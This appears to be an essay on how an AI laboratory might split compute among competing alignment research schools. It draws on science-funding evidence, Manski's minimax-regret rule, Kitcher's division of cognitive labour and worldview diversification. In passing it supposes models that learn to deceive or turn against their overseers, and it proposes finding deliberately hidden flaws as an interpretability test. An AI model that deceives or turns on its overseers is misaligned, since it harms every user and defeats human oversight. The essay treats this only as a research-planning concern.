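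*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. Because the institute had not chosen its investigators at random, the study dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. It then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators and compared how much each group's output changed.

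Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. Failures rose too, with 35% more papers that did worse than anything the scientist had written before appointment. If the institute had merely picked the best scientists, we would expect fewer failures, so this suggests that the investigators were taking more risks. But the institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks anyway.

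The study's most important limitation for someone dividing 100 units of compute is that Howard Hughes investigators had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The programme also combined long-term funding, freedom to change direction and detailed feedback, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

Upper-tail scoring would not save a project that no reviewer supports, such as one that Azoulay and colleagues describe. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and unanimously rejected the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi got the grant, put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway, and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. The project survived because he could ignore the reviewers. A laboratory could allow something similar by letting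 each school spend a small part of its compute on projects that its own reward model scores badly.

### Mistaken supporters

Upper-tail scoring also selects ideas that raters score highly by mistake. Suppose 1 in 100 unusual ideas is a hit, and ten raters judge each idea independently. Each rater gives a 5 to half of the hits and, by mistake, to 5% of the other ideas.

| Number of 5s required | Ideas that pass | Chance that a passing idea is a hit |
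|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| At least two | 9.5% | 10% |
| At least three | 2.1% | 45% |

If an idea needs only one champion to pass, 407 of every 1,000 ideas pass, and only about ten of them are hits. Venture firms can use this rule because a partner who champions an investment has looked into it, whereas a rater may spend ten minutes on an idea. Requiring three supporters removes most of the false positives and loses only about one hit in twenty. But this relies on raters making independent mistakes, and three members of school B who share a false assumption are closer to one supporter than to three.

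Like any other reward-model score, a predicted upper-tail score is safer for choosing among finished proposals than for training agents.

Supporters also tend to overestimate a project's chance of success. In Coefficient Giving's example, if the real chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 5%, the risky grant is worth half as much as the safe one. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates are more often too high than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants when it is very uncertain. Its staff forecast the chance of success and track the results, which works for a chance of 30% but not for very long shots. Someone who makes 200 bets and gives each a 1% chance expects two successes. If the true chance is 0.5%, they should expect one, so getting one or two would not show which figure was right.

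Nobody has tested hits-based funding well as a whole. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford responds to Holden Karnofsky's case for it at Open Philanthropy. Hurford worries that unless funders are skilled at choosing, the approach amounts to giving at random, and that the famous successes may be survivorship bias, since nobody tells stories about the bets that failed. Hurford offered to pay for a study comparing large foundations that took risks to large foundations that relied on evidence. The project ended in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants.

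### Recognising a hit

Investors eventually find out which investments succeeded, because a company either makes money or fails. Coefficient Giving can often tell whether its grants succeeded, too. For example, it acknowledges that the gene-drive research it funded against malaria has not yet saved lives. In alignment, a method that works and one that only appears to work may produce the same test results until someone deploys a very capable model. Hurford makes a similar point about work on existential risks, whose value "may never be known".

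Developers have to choose a method over its rivals before it can prevent a disaster, so a long shot's expected value depends on whether they would recognise that it works. This is true even though preventing a disaster is just as valuable if nobody ever knows it happened. If developers would recognise a real solution only half the time, and would otherwise use something else, the long shot's expected value falls by half. Work that helps people recognise a solution therefore makes every other bet worth more.

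A better reply is to decide in advance what a success would look like. Coefficient Giving does not require strong evidence that a project will work, but it won't fund one if it is unsure what success would mean. For each long shot, a school could write down a result, a date and the names of people outside the school who agree that the result would change their minds. For an interpretability project, the result might be finding flaws that another team has hidden in a model. Choosing a result in advance is harder in agent foundations, where the most original work may begin before anyone knows what it will produce. A strict rule would leave such work unfunded unless it has a guaranteed budget.

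Staged funding reduces the compute used on projects that fail. Suppose a full project takes 10 units of compute and 1 in 10 is a hit. Suppose also that a pilot takes 1 unit, and that 90% of hits and 20% of other projects pass it. Piloting ten ideas uses 10 units, and running the 2.7 that pass on average uses another 27. The laboratory finds an average of 0.9 hits for 37 units, or about 2.4 per 100 units, compared with 1 per 100 without pilots.

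The first review, however, should be lenient. Howard Hughes investigators published no more than the comparison group for about three years, and pulled ahead only after four or five. A strict review in the third year could have ended the programme. At the first review, the institute dropped 15.5% of investigators, and their recent achievements had little effect on who stayed. At the second, it dropped 28.3% of those who remained, and achievements mattered much more. The venture firms that Malenko and colleagues studied also become stricter over time, requiring only one champion at first but a majority later. Early citations would be a particularly poor basis for a first review. Nesvisky (2016), summarising work by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, reports that highly novel papers have less impact than others at first and more later. AARs work much faster than biologists, but other researchers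 may take just as long to recognise what the agents have found.

A pilot also has to be informative. If hits and other projects were equally likely to pass, say half the time, ten ideas would use 60 units and yield 0.5 hits, or 0.83 per 100 units, which is worse than running the full projects without pilots. Some of school C's ideas may have no informative pilot, and the budget holder then has to fund the whole project or reject it.

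## Splitting compute when chances of success cannot be estimated

A budget holder can compare even a very unlikely project with a safe one if people accept the odds of success, but not if nobody can defend those odds. School C's chance of success is recorded as 0.01 to 0.20, so if success were worth 100 points, the expected value of funding C could be anywhere from 1 to 20 points.

Planners call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Alignment schools disagree about all three. A school's chance of success can be deeply uncertain without being low. School A may well have the best chance of the three schools, but its range of 0.06 to 0.54 is too wide for the earlier formulas.

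Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that no single rule is optimal in this position, though several are reasonable. Almost everyone agrees on dropping any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. This removes none of the three schools, since even C beats A if C ends up at 0.20 and A at 0.06.

### Balancing two kinds of mistake

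Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, makes the case for splitting with an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and it kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment and either save or lose them all, or it can give each treatment to half the population and be certain of saving half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

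If the two treatments are equally likely to work, splitting patients between them saves no more lives on average than giving everyone the same one. Splitting rules out both the worst outcome and the best one.

Manski adds that if the disease came in two waves, the first would show which treatment works, and the agency could save everyone in the second. In this example, the agency would learn the answer even if it gave everyone in the first wave the same treatment. Splitting is more informative when one option is familiar and the other is new, because using only the familiar one reveals nothing about the new one.

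Manski uses regret to work out how much the new option should get. Regret is the value lost by choosing one allocation when another would have turned out best. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose option A is known to produce W(A), option B could produce anything from L(B) to U(B), and W(A) lies between those bounds. Let d be the fraction that goes to B.

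- If B turns out as well as possible, the mistake was leaving anything in A, and the regret is (1 − d) × (U(B) − W(A)).
- If B turns out as badly as possible, the mistake was putting anything into B, and the regret is d × (W(A) − L(B)).

Raising d lowers the regret in the good case and increases it in the bad one. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens at

d = (U(B) − W(A)) / (U(B) − L(B))

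B's share of the compute is the most that B could gain over A, divided by that gain plus the most that B could lose. The formula needs no probabilities, and it gives B a share whenever B might be better than A.

### The curriculum example

Manski's adaptive version of the rule recalculates the share whenever new results narrow the bounds. In his example, a school district is considering a summer programme to prepare students for high school. Under the existing curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. Before the programme starts, the average for its students could be anything from 0 to 4. After each year, the lower bound is the average number of grades completed so far, and the upper bound adds one grade for each remaining year.

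| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new students who get it | Average grades completed by all those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–4 | 32.5% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.9–3.9 | 40% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.7–3.7 | 50% | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.4–3.4 | 70% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% | 3.10 |

Each group of students gets the split with the smallest maximum regret given what the district knows at the time, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones. Manski contrasts this with drug trials, which typically give a new drug to two or three thousand people when hundreds of thousands or millions might need it.

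The programme in this example works, but if only half its students had passed each year, the share would have fallen from 32.5% to 27%, then 15%, then zero. The first group would have completed 0.23 fewer grades on average than under the old curriculum.

The district also learns something every year, because each year settles one of the four grades. Alignment researchers have no such guarantee. If a quarter's work leaves B's bounds unchanged, recalculating the share will give the same result.

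### Applying the rule to schools

A school's yield is the value, in points, that one unit of compute produces there. If A's yield is known to be 0.3 and B's lies between 0 and 0.5, B's share is (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0), or 40%. With 100 units, A gets 60 and B gets 40, and the laboratory loses at most 12 points compared with the best choice. Giving everything to A risks losing 20 points, and giving everything to B risks losing 30.

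A favoured school's yield is rarely known this well. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a version of the formula for two uncertain options:

B's share = M(B) / (M(A) + M(B))

M(B) is the most by which B could beat A, and M(A) is the most by which A could beat B. Suppose, for example, that the recorded prospects can stand in for yields, so A's yield is between 0.06 and 0.54 and B's is between 0.10 and 0.32. Then M(B) is 0.32 − 0.06 = 0.26 and M(A) is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44. Dividing 100 units in proportion to these margins gives B 37 and A 63.

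This assumes that A can be at its worst while B is at its best. That is plausible if A works on iterative alignment and B on control, because a discovery that models easily learn to deceive would hurt A's agenda and make B's safeguards more valuable. If the two yields rose and fell together, B's yield could exceed A's by at most 0.04, while A's could exceed B's by up to 0.22, so B would get only 15 units. The laboratory has more reason to split its compute between schools with opposing assumptions than between schools that share them.

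Minimax regret always splits the compute between two schools when either could be better, but with three schools it can give a small minority school nothing. Adding C, with its range of 0.01 to 0.20, leaves the best split at 63 units for A, 37 for B and none for C. If C were the best school, the laboratory would lose at most 12.5 points by not funding it. The laboratory already risks losing 16.3 points by misjudging A and B, and moving units to C would increase that risk.

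### Who sets the bounds

If B's advocates persuade the laboratory to raise B's upper bound from 0.5 to 1.2, B's share rises from 40% to 75% without anyone running an experiment. If B then turns out to be worthless, the laboratory loses 22.5 points instead of 12. An upper bound of 3 would give B 90%. A's members have the opposite incentive, since B gets nothing if they persuade the laboratory to lower B's upper bound to 0.3. Raising B's lower bound from 0 to 0.2, with the upper bound still at 0.5, would also increase its share from 40% to 67%. In the three-school example, C would go from nothing to 14 units if its upper bound rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

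Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lists several ways researchers express more certainty than their evidence supports. One is "conflating science and advocacy", which means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance. Another is "dueling certitudes", in which two sides make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. A school that sets its own bounds and knows the formula will be tempted to choose assumptions that produce the bounds it wants. If each school also sets its rivals' bounds, the laboratory will probably get dueling certitudes.

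Manski's general remedy is to rely on weak assumptions, because more people can accept what follows from them. A laboratory can apply this by using only bounds that people outside the school also consider possible, even if unlikely. It should settle the bounds before anyone calculates the shares. It can also fix in advance a single value of complete success for every school. A school could then argue that it needs less compute to succeed, a claim others can examine, but not that its own success would be worth ten times as much as anyone else's.

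A different measure of value would also make exaggeration less rewarding. The formulas so far treat 100 points as twice as good as 50. Manski also gives a formula for when value grows with the logarithm of the total, so each doubling adds the same value. With A's yield known to be 0.3 and B's lower bound at 0, this formula gives B 29% of the compute when its upper bound is 0.5 and 43% when it is 1.2. B's share stays below half however high its advocates push the upper bound. But a school with a real chance of an enormous success would also stay below half, which conflicts with the case for funding rare, large successes.

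Even careful bounds cover only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", because the decision maker has to list the possible states of the world beforehand. An agenda that nobody has proposed yet has no bounds, so it gets no compute.

### Other rules on the same numbers

The table compares four rules when A's yield is known to be 0.3 and B's lower bound is 0. Each cell shows how many of the 100 units go to B, and then the most the laboratory could lose compared with the best choice.

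| Rule | B's upper bound is 0.5 | B's upper bound is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, all yields equally likely | 0 units, 20 points | 100 units, 30 points |
| Maximin | 0 units, 20 points | 0 units, 90 points |
| Equal shares | 50 units, 15 points | 50 units, 45 points |
| Minimax regret | 40 units, 12 points | 75 units, 22.5 points |

Calculating expected value requires a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before the evidence comes in. If every yield from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely for B, B averages 0.25, which is below A's 0.3, so A gets all 100 units. Once the upper bound passes 0.6, B's average passes 0.3 and B gets all 100 units. A tiny disagreement about the prior can therefore move the entire budget. Anyone who trusts the prior should still maximize expected value. With an upper bound of 0.5, the minimax-regret split produces 28 points on average and backing A alone produces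 30, so protecting against a large mistake lowers the average by 2 points. Dominitz and Manski object that people often have little credible basis for choosing a prior.

Maximin picks the allocation with the best worst case. Since B might yield nothing, it gives everything to A, however good B might be. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a broad class of problems maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. With the recorded ranges, though, maximin would give everything to B rather than to the favourite, A, because B's range starts at 0.10 and A's at 0.06. Maximin suits a budget holder who cares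 only about avoiding the worst result and not about missed opportunities.

Minimax regret treats a missed gain as being as bad as a loss of the same size. A technical weakness, shown by Montiel Olea and colleagues, is that infinitely many decision rules can tie for the smallest maximum regret when noisy data leave the better option very uncertain. Two laboratories could therefore both follow minimax regret and choose different splits from the same results.

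### When equal shares are reasonable

Equal shares don't require estimates of probabilities or bounds, so they are hard to manipulate once everyone agrees on the list of schools. *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011) gives a mathematical justification for them. It considers an investor who has a best guess about the distribution of returns on several assets but accepts that the true distribution could be any within a certain distance of that guess. The investor wants to minimise risk under the worst of these distributions. As the distance grows, the best portfolio approaches equal shares.

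A simplified version with three schools shows why. The midpoints of the recorded ranges give best guesses of 0.30 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.105 for C. If these guesses could be too high by a combined total of e, the worst case is that the whole error falls on the school with the largest share. The laboratory can limit this loss by making the largest share smaller. If e is below 0.09, A should get all the compute. Between 0.09 and 0.30, A and B should get half each, and above 0.30 all three schools should get a third.

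In this version, equal thirds are best only when the possible error is larger than A's estimated yield. If A's yield fell that far below the estimate, its research would have done harm. Choosing equal shares therefore requires more pessimism than the recorded ranges support.

Pflug and colleagues tested their result on seven market indices, using 151 weekly returns. For one common measure of risk, equal shares became optimal at about a third of the uncertainty that their general proof requires. For another, the best portfolio came close to equal shares but never reached them. Pflug and colleagues say they are not recommending equal shares in general. In *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (2017), Pflug and Pohl confirm the result but note that investors can often estimate each asset's own returns accurately.

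*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* applies the result to charitable giving and states the conditions it requires. The donor must be similarly uncertain about every option, returns must not increase with scale, and money given to one option must not change what another achieves. If one option is much better understood and looks good, the donor might choose only that one. An equal split therefore makes more sense between two schools that are both hard to test than between A and C, if A has years of benchmark results and C has none.

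An equal split also depends on how the laboratory counts the schools. Pflug and colleagues describe experiments by Benartzi and Thaler in which people choosing pension funds put more of their money into stocks when the menu included more stock funds. The merge-or-split test guards against the same effect among schools.

### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving has faced a similar problem for a decade. It uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor or preventing catastrophes. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why the funder puts substantial resources behind every worldview that it finds highly plausible.

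One reason to spread money across worldviews is diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and giving a worldview ten times as much money only doubles what it achieves. If a tenth of the budget produces 5 points in the best worldview and 1 in each of the others, splitting the budget evenly produces 5 + 9 = 14 points, while putting it all into the best one produces 10. Karnofsky admits that this argument fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the rest.

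Another reason is fairness between people with different values. Before learning which of them will be rich, they might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. Under the same diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would lose at most half of what it could have achieved, while the other causes would gain far more. A funder that works on several causes also gains staff and knowledge that it can use if its opinion changes.

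Coefficient Giving's more recent *Worldview Diversification* relies mainly on the claim that some values have no common scale, so no neutral calculation can rank them. It acknowledges that this claim is controversial and that it has no precise formula for the shares. It also says that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) criticises fixed budgets for each area. If one area has unusually good projects this year and another has them next year, fixed budgets fund weak projects in both years while rejecting strong ones. Suppose an extra unit of compute produces 4 points for school A and 1 for school B this quarter, and the reverse next quarter. If B lends A 10 units now and gets them back next quarter, each school loses 10 points in one quarter and gains 40 in the other. Both end up 30 points ahead by their own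 standards, so they don't need to agree on how A's points compare with B's.

According to the essay, the funder should ideally estimate how much progress in one area is worth relative to progress in another, but such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative causes. Arranging for schools to lend each other compute is easier.

The argument from incompatible values is weaker for alignment schools than for Coefficient Giving's causes. Alignment researchers disagree partly about what matters, but much of their disagreement is about facts, such as how easily models learn to deceive. The arguments from diminishing returns and the ability to change course apply better to alignment schools. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) makes a related case for hedging across assumptions. It argues that the controversial work of MIRI, a research institute, is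 valuable partly because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

Coefficient Giving also argues that philanthropists can take more risk than investors because they face no equivalent of bankruptcy. This argument is less reassuring in alignment, where backing only one agenda might leave developers with no working method when they need one.

### When the value of each part does not add up

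Manski's formula assumes that the value of a split is the sum of the values of its parts. In the x-pox example, saving half the population is half as good as saving everyone. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that most work on these problems makes the same assumption, which rules out spillovers from one part to another.

Manski describes a case where diversification fails. Governments could try different carbon policies on different companies and households, but all emissions affect the same climate. A widely deployed AI model may be similar. If a company sells one model to everybody, it can't protect half its users with school A's method and half with school B's, because a model that turns against its overseers could harm every user.

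Minimax regret can still help with a single shared choice. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy, using 100 model structures from published research to find one policy with the smallest maximum regret. When there are two options and splitting is impossible, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recommends the one that would have received more than half in a split. If B's upper bound is 0.5, that option is A, and the largest possible loss rises from 12 points with a split to 20 without one. If the bound is 1.2, the choice is B, and the largest possible loss rises from 22.5 points to 30.

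Dividing research compute differs from choosing a method for a deployed model because the laboratory can fund both schools, compare their findings, and later choose one method or, if the two are compatible, use both on the same model. The best split depends on how much each school can achieve with only part of the compute, which could be more or less than a proportional share of what it would achieve with all of it.

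Suppose, as with x-pox, that exactly one of two agendas is viable and nobody knows which. Under the earlier model of diminishing returns with s at 30, the viable agenda has a 96% chance of success with 100 units of compute and an 81% chance with 50. An equal split gives the laboratory an 81% chance of success whichever agenda is viable, while giving all the compute to one school yields a chance of either 96% or zero. Splitting is much more attractive here than in the x-pox example, where half the treatment saved only half the people.

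The opposite happens if an agenda achieves nothing until it has received 60 units. An equal split then guarantees failure. Even tossing a coin to decide which school gets everything would be better, since the viable agenda would have a 50% chance of getting enough compute. Before using Manski's formula, the laboratory should therefore ask each school how little compute could produce a useful result, and rule out any split that gives a funded school less than that.

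## Reserving a share for minority schools

Several of the rules so far leave school C with almost nothing. The best split in the running example gave it 3 of the 100 units, and minimax regret gave it none. A reserved share overrides those calculations by guaranteeing a school a fraction of the laboratory's compute regardless of its current scores. Most of the theoretical work on reserved shares comes from philosophers of science, who have asked why a community should keep some members working on a theory that the rest think is probably wrong.

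### Keeping some workers on the less likely theory

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures and build models. Any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it, although each made a sensible choice.

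In Kitcher's model, n workers succeed with a method with probability p × (1 − exp(−kn)). This is the formula from the running example, with k equal to 1/s. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both work, so their chances simply add up. With N workers in total, the best number for the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and the community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. For schools A and B, with chances of 0.5 and 0.2, the difference in logarithms is 0.92. When s is 30, kN is 3.3, so A should get about 64 units and B about 36. When s is 200, kN is only 0.5 and A should get everything.

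Kitcher thinks science was better off because two scientists held on to unpopular theories. Joseph Priestley went on defending the phlogiston theory of combustion after nearly every other chemist had dropped it. Alexander du Toit defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Only du Toit turned out to be right. A laboratory that reserves compute for unpopular schools should expect to fund more that are wrong than right, which is a reason to keep the reserve small.

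The model also assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer and that all the scientists judge methods by the same standard, but alignment schools meet neither condition. Kitcher says that different standards would only complicate the problem. However, a share for C, like one for any long shot, is worth little if nobody would recognise success.

### Why ambition is not enough

Scientists might spread themselves out without any planner. Kitcher considers researchers who care only about winning a prize, and who share their method's chance of winning equally with everyone else using it. Some of them will leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. With 100 such scientists and s at 30, nobody gains by moving once 87 work on A and 13 on B. On Kitcher's assumptions, this split gives the community a 54.3% chance of success, compared with 48.2% if everyone works on A and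 58.1% with the best division, which puts about three times as many people on B.

It can fail completely when a method needs many workers to produce any results. A scientist who switches alone achieves nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is for laboratory heads to move whole groups at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that each scientist in the model weighs a programme's chance of success against the credit they would expect from success. More scientists join the promising programmes, but not all do. Strevens argues that the custom works especially well when, as in the running example, a second success adds little.

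Rubin and Schneider object that individual scientists assign credit, not the community as a whole. Each scientist credits whoever they hear about first, which gives well-connected people an advantage. In 1932 John von Neumann published an alleged proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann found a flaw in it in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell independently found the same flaw in 1964 and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider argue that this process can move the division of labour away from the best one. If schools A and C made the same discovery, C could easily be overlooked as Hermann was, since most researchers would hear about the discovery from A's much larger membership.

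In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens also considers several ways the credit system can fail, leaving far too many researchers in one programme. He notes that grant agencies try to draw people into neglected areas, but have minuscule power compared with an imaginary superintendent who controls the whole distribution of researchers. Someone who controls the compute for a laboratory's AARs is much closer to that superintendent. AARs don't compete for prizes, so they have no reason to leave a crowded agenda unless someone builds in a substitute. Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) makes the general point that a good division depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand.

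Minority work can also help the majority. In the simulations in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), "mavericks" made "followers" more productive, and mixed populations did best in many kinds of research.

### Dropping an option too early

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But the stain Palmer used was bad at revealing the bacterium responsible. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that this bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005.

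The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case in 2010 to introduce a model of how a community drops the better option. Simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of connected colleagues. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on the better method less often than groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. In the fully connected groups, when the better method did badly by chance, everyone saw the results at once and abandoned it, so nobody produced the results that would have corrected the mistake.

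Stubborn starting beliefs also protected against this. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore recommends diversity that lasts long enough to test each option and then ends.

The size of the effect depends on how hard the problem is. Zollman's two methods differ by only one success in 1,000 attempts, so a group that picks the worse one loses almost nothing. They are also hard to tell apart, because chance typically changes the count by about 16. Rosenstock and colleagues replied in 2017 that restricting communication brings little benefit on easier problems and slows everyone down. The sensible course for a laboratory is to let every school see every result and protect only the minority schools' share of compute. The schools' frozen reward models already make them stubborn, so isolating them as well would risk the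 permanent disagreement seen in Zollman's simulations.

### Which schools qualify

The laboratory first has to establish that a candidate differs from the schools it already funds, by applying the merge-or-split test to their ratings. The candidate should also reject some assumption that the favoured school depends on, because two schools that differ only in taste could fail together. It should have at least one experiment ready that needs the compute. It should also be short of compute elsewhere, since a school that three other laboratories already support doesn't need a reserved share.

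A candidate school should not have to convince a panel drawn mostly from the favoured school. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. Most of the bias arose at the first stage, when panel members had only a short description of the project and the applicant's CV. Choosing schools for the reserve in this way could reproduce the preference the reserve was meant to correct.

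A long application would also waste researchers' time. Schweiger and colleagues report that writing a research proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. If ten groups each spent 25 eight-hour days applying for a single reserve of 10 units, worth $220,000, their time would cost $300,000 at $150 an hour. Two pages and a set of ratings should be enough.

As with equal shares, a guarantee per school rewards a school for splitting in two. If C splits, its members get 20 units instead of 10, and A has 70 left. If both halves pursue the same agenda, the laboratory's overall chance of success falls from 51.0% to 50.8% when s is 30, and from 17.7% to 16.4% when s is 200. One split does little harm, but other schools will notice that it worked. Such a split is fairly easy to spot, because the new school appears soon after the laboratory announces the reserve, shares most of its raters and code with the old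 one, and proposes experiments that the old school's reward model scores just as highly. Besides testing whether the two schools differ, the laboratory can fix the total reserve at 20 units. A split by C then takes compute from B, so B's members have a reason to check whether the split is genuine.

### The smallest useful share

The smallest share that lets a school run its experiments varies a great deal between schools. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's loop of five agents working for 48 hours uses 240 AAR-hours, or about a quarter of a unit, so a school that works this way could run experiments with almost any share. A school that has to train its own large model might need 15 units for its first result, so a share of 10 units would be wasted.

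Returns can also start slowly without a sharp minimum. Kitcher's second formula describes this case. If m is the amount of compute at which a school reaches its full prospect p, and x is the amount it gets, its chance of success is

p × (3(x/m)² − 2(x/m)³)

for x up to m. Suppose B and C each need 40 units. With 10 units, a quarter of what it needs, each school reaches only 16% of its full prospect. Splitting a reserve of 20 equally would give a 4.6% chance that at least one succeeds. Giving all 20 to B would take B halfway to its full prospect, for a 10% chance. The laboratory should then fund the schools in turn. This applies when the compute has to arrive together, as it does for one large training run. If small experiments can build on one another, 10 units a quarter will add up to 40 within a year.

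A share that is too small can also mislead. In Kitcher's model of rival theories, one theory's failure settles the dispute only if enough people worked on it to give it a chance of succeeding. If C needs 40 units but gets 10 and finds nothing, A's members may cite that as evidence against C's agenda, although it is hardly evidence.

### What the reserve costs

Suppose the laboratory gives B and C 10 units each and A the other 80. The table uses the success model from the running example, with each agenda independent of the others. In the last two rows, A's agenda has a 6% chance of being viable, the bottom of its recorded range, instead of 50%.

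| A's chance of being viable | Units for A/B/C | Chance of success, s = 30 | Chance of success, s = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100/0/0 | 48.2% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 80/10/10 | 51.0% | 17.7% |
| 6% | 100/0/0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 6% | 80/10/10 | 13.5% | 3.4% |

If the laboratory is right about A, the reserve raises the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points when A's returns flatten early (s = 30) and lowers it by 2.0 points when they don't (s = 200). The reserve helps as long as s is below about 49. For a budget holder who thinks 30 and 200 are equally likely, the average chance of success is 34.3% with the reserve and 33.9% without it. If the laboratory has badly overestimated A, the reserve more than doubles the chance of success when s is 30.

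Most of the gain comes from B. With A at 50% and s at 30, B's 10 units add 2.3 of the 2.8 points, and C's add 0.5. The argument for C's share therefore has to rest on doubts about the estimates.

### How long it lasts and what ends it

The term should be long enough for a sound agenda to produce a clear result. Suppose C's agenda is sound and each of its projects uses 0.8 units and has a 10% chance of a clear result. Ten units are enough for 12 projects in a quarter. If the laboratory ended the reserve after one quarter without a clear result, it would have a 28% chance of dropping a sound agenda. If it waited two quarters, which is enough time for 25 projects, the risk would fall to 7%.

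At the end of the term, the laboratory has to decide how much the failures count. If C has used 40 units without success and s is 30, the chance that its agenda is viable has fallen from 10% to 2.8%, and there is a good case for stopping. If s is 200, the chance has fallen only to 8.3%, because even a viable agenda would probably not have succeeded with 40 units. The laboratory should write down its estimate of s when it grants the share, because afterwards C's members will be tempted to say they needed more units, and A's members will be tempted to say C had plenty.

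Other events should end a share early. An experiment may refute the assumption that made the school different, or another funder may take over funding it. A school may do so well that it can compete for compute in the ordinary way. Its reserved units should then go to another school.

Renewing a share only for schools with recent successes would be a mistake. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulated 100 research groups, some cautious and some risk-taking. Cautious groups succeeded 80% of the time and earned one point of credit per success. Risky groups succeeded less often, and some had no chance at all, but each success earned between 2 and 20 points. The groups with the most credit were the most likely to found new groups, while old ones closed. When new groups inherited their founders' success rate, risk-taking had an advantage because of a few big winners.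 When they couldn't inherit it, selection worked against risky research, even though nobody had decided to stop it. AARs can copy a method exactly, so they may pass on more than a professor can, but a school that had one brilliant idea may still not have another.

O'Connor mentions that the NIH created its high-risk, high-reward awards to counter a perceived drift towards cautious science. Those awards favour risky projects, whereas a share reserved for a school also covers its routine work, such as replicating its own results, which may be what the school most needs.

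A reserve with a fixed expiry date can lapse and interrupt research, as happened with the US small-business research programme. Federal law had required agencies with large research budgets to spend at least 3.2% of their outside research money on small firms through the programme, but the programme's authority then ran out for six months. *SBA Innovation Office Faces June 2026 Budget Hearing* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that the gap halted $1.2 billion in NIH awards. Congress renewed the programme in March 2026, and by June the Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding contracts again (Host, 2026, *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts*). A lapse like this stops good and bad projects alike. A laboratory that reserves a share for minority schools can avoid one by deciding on renewal a quarter before the term ends and letting experiments already under way finish.

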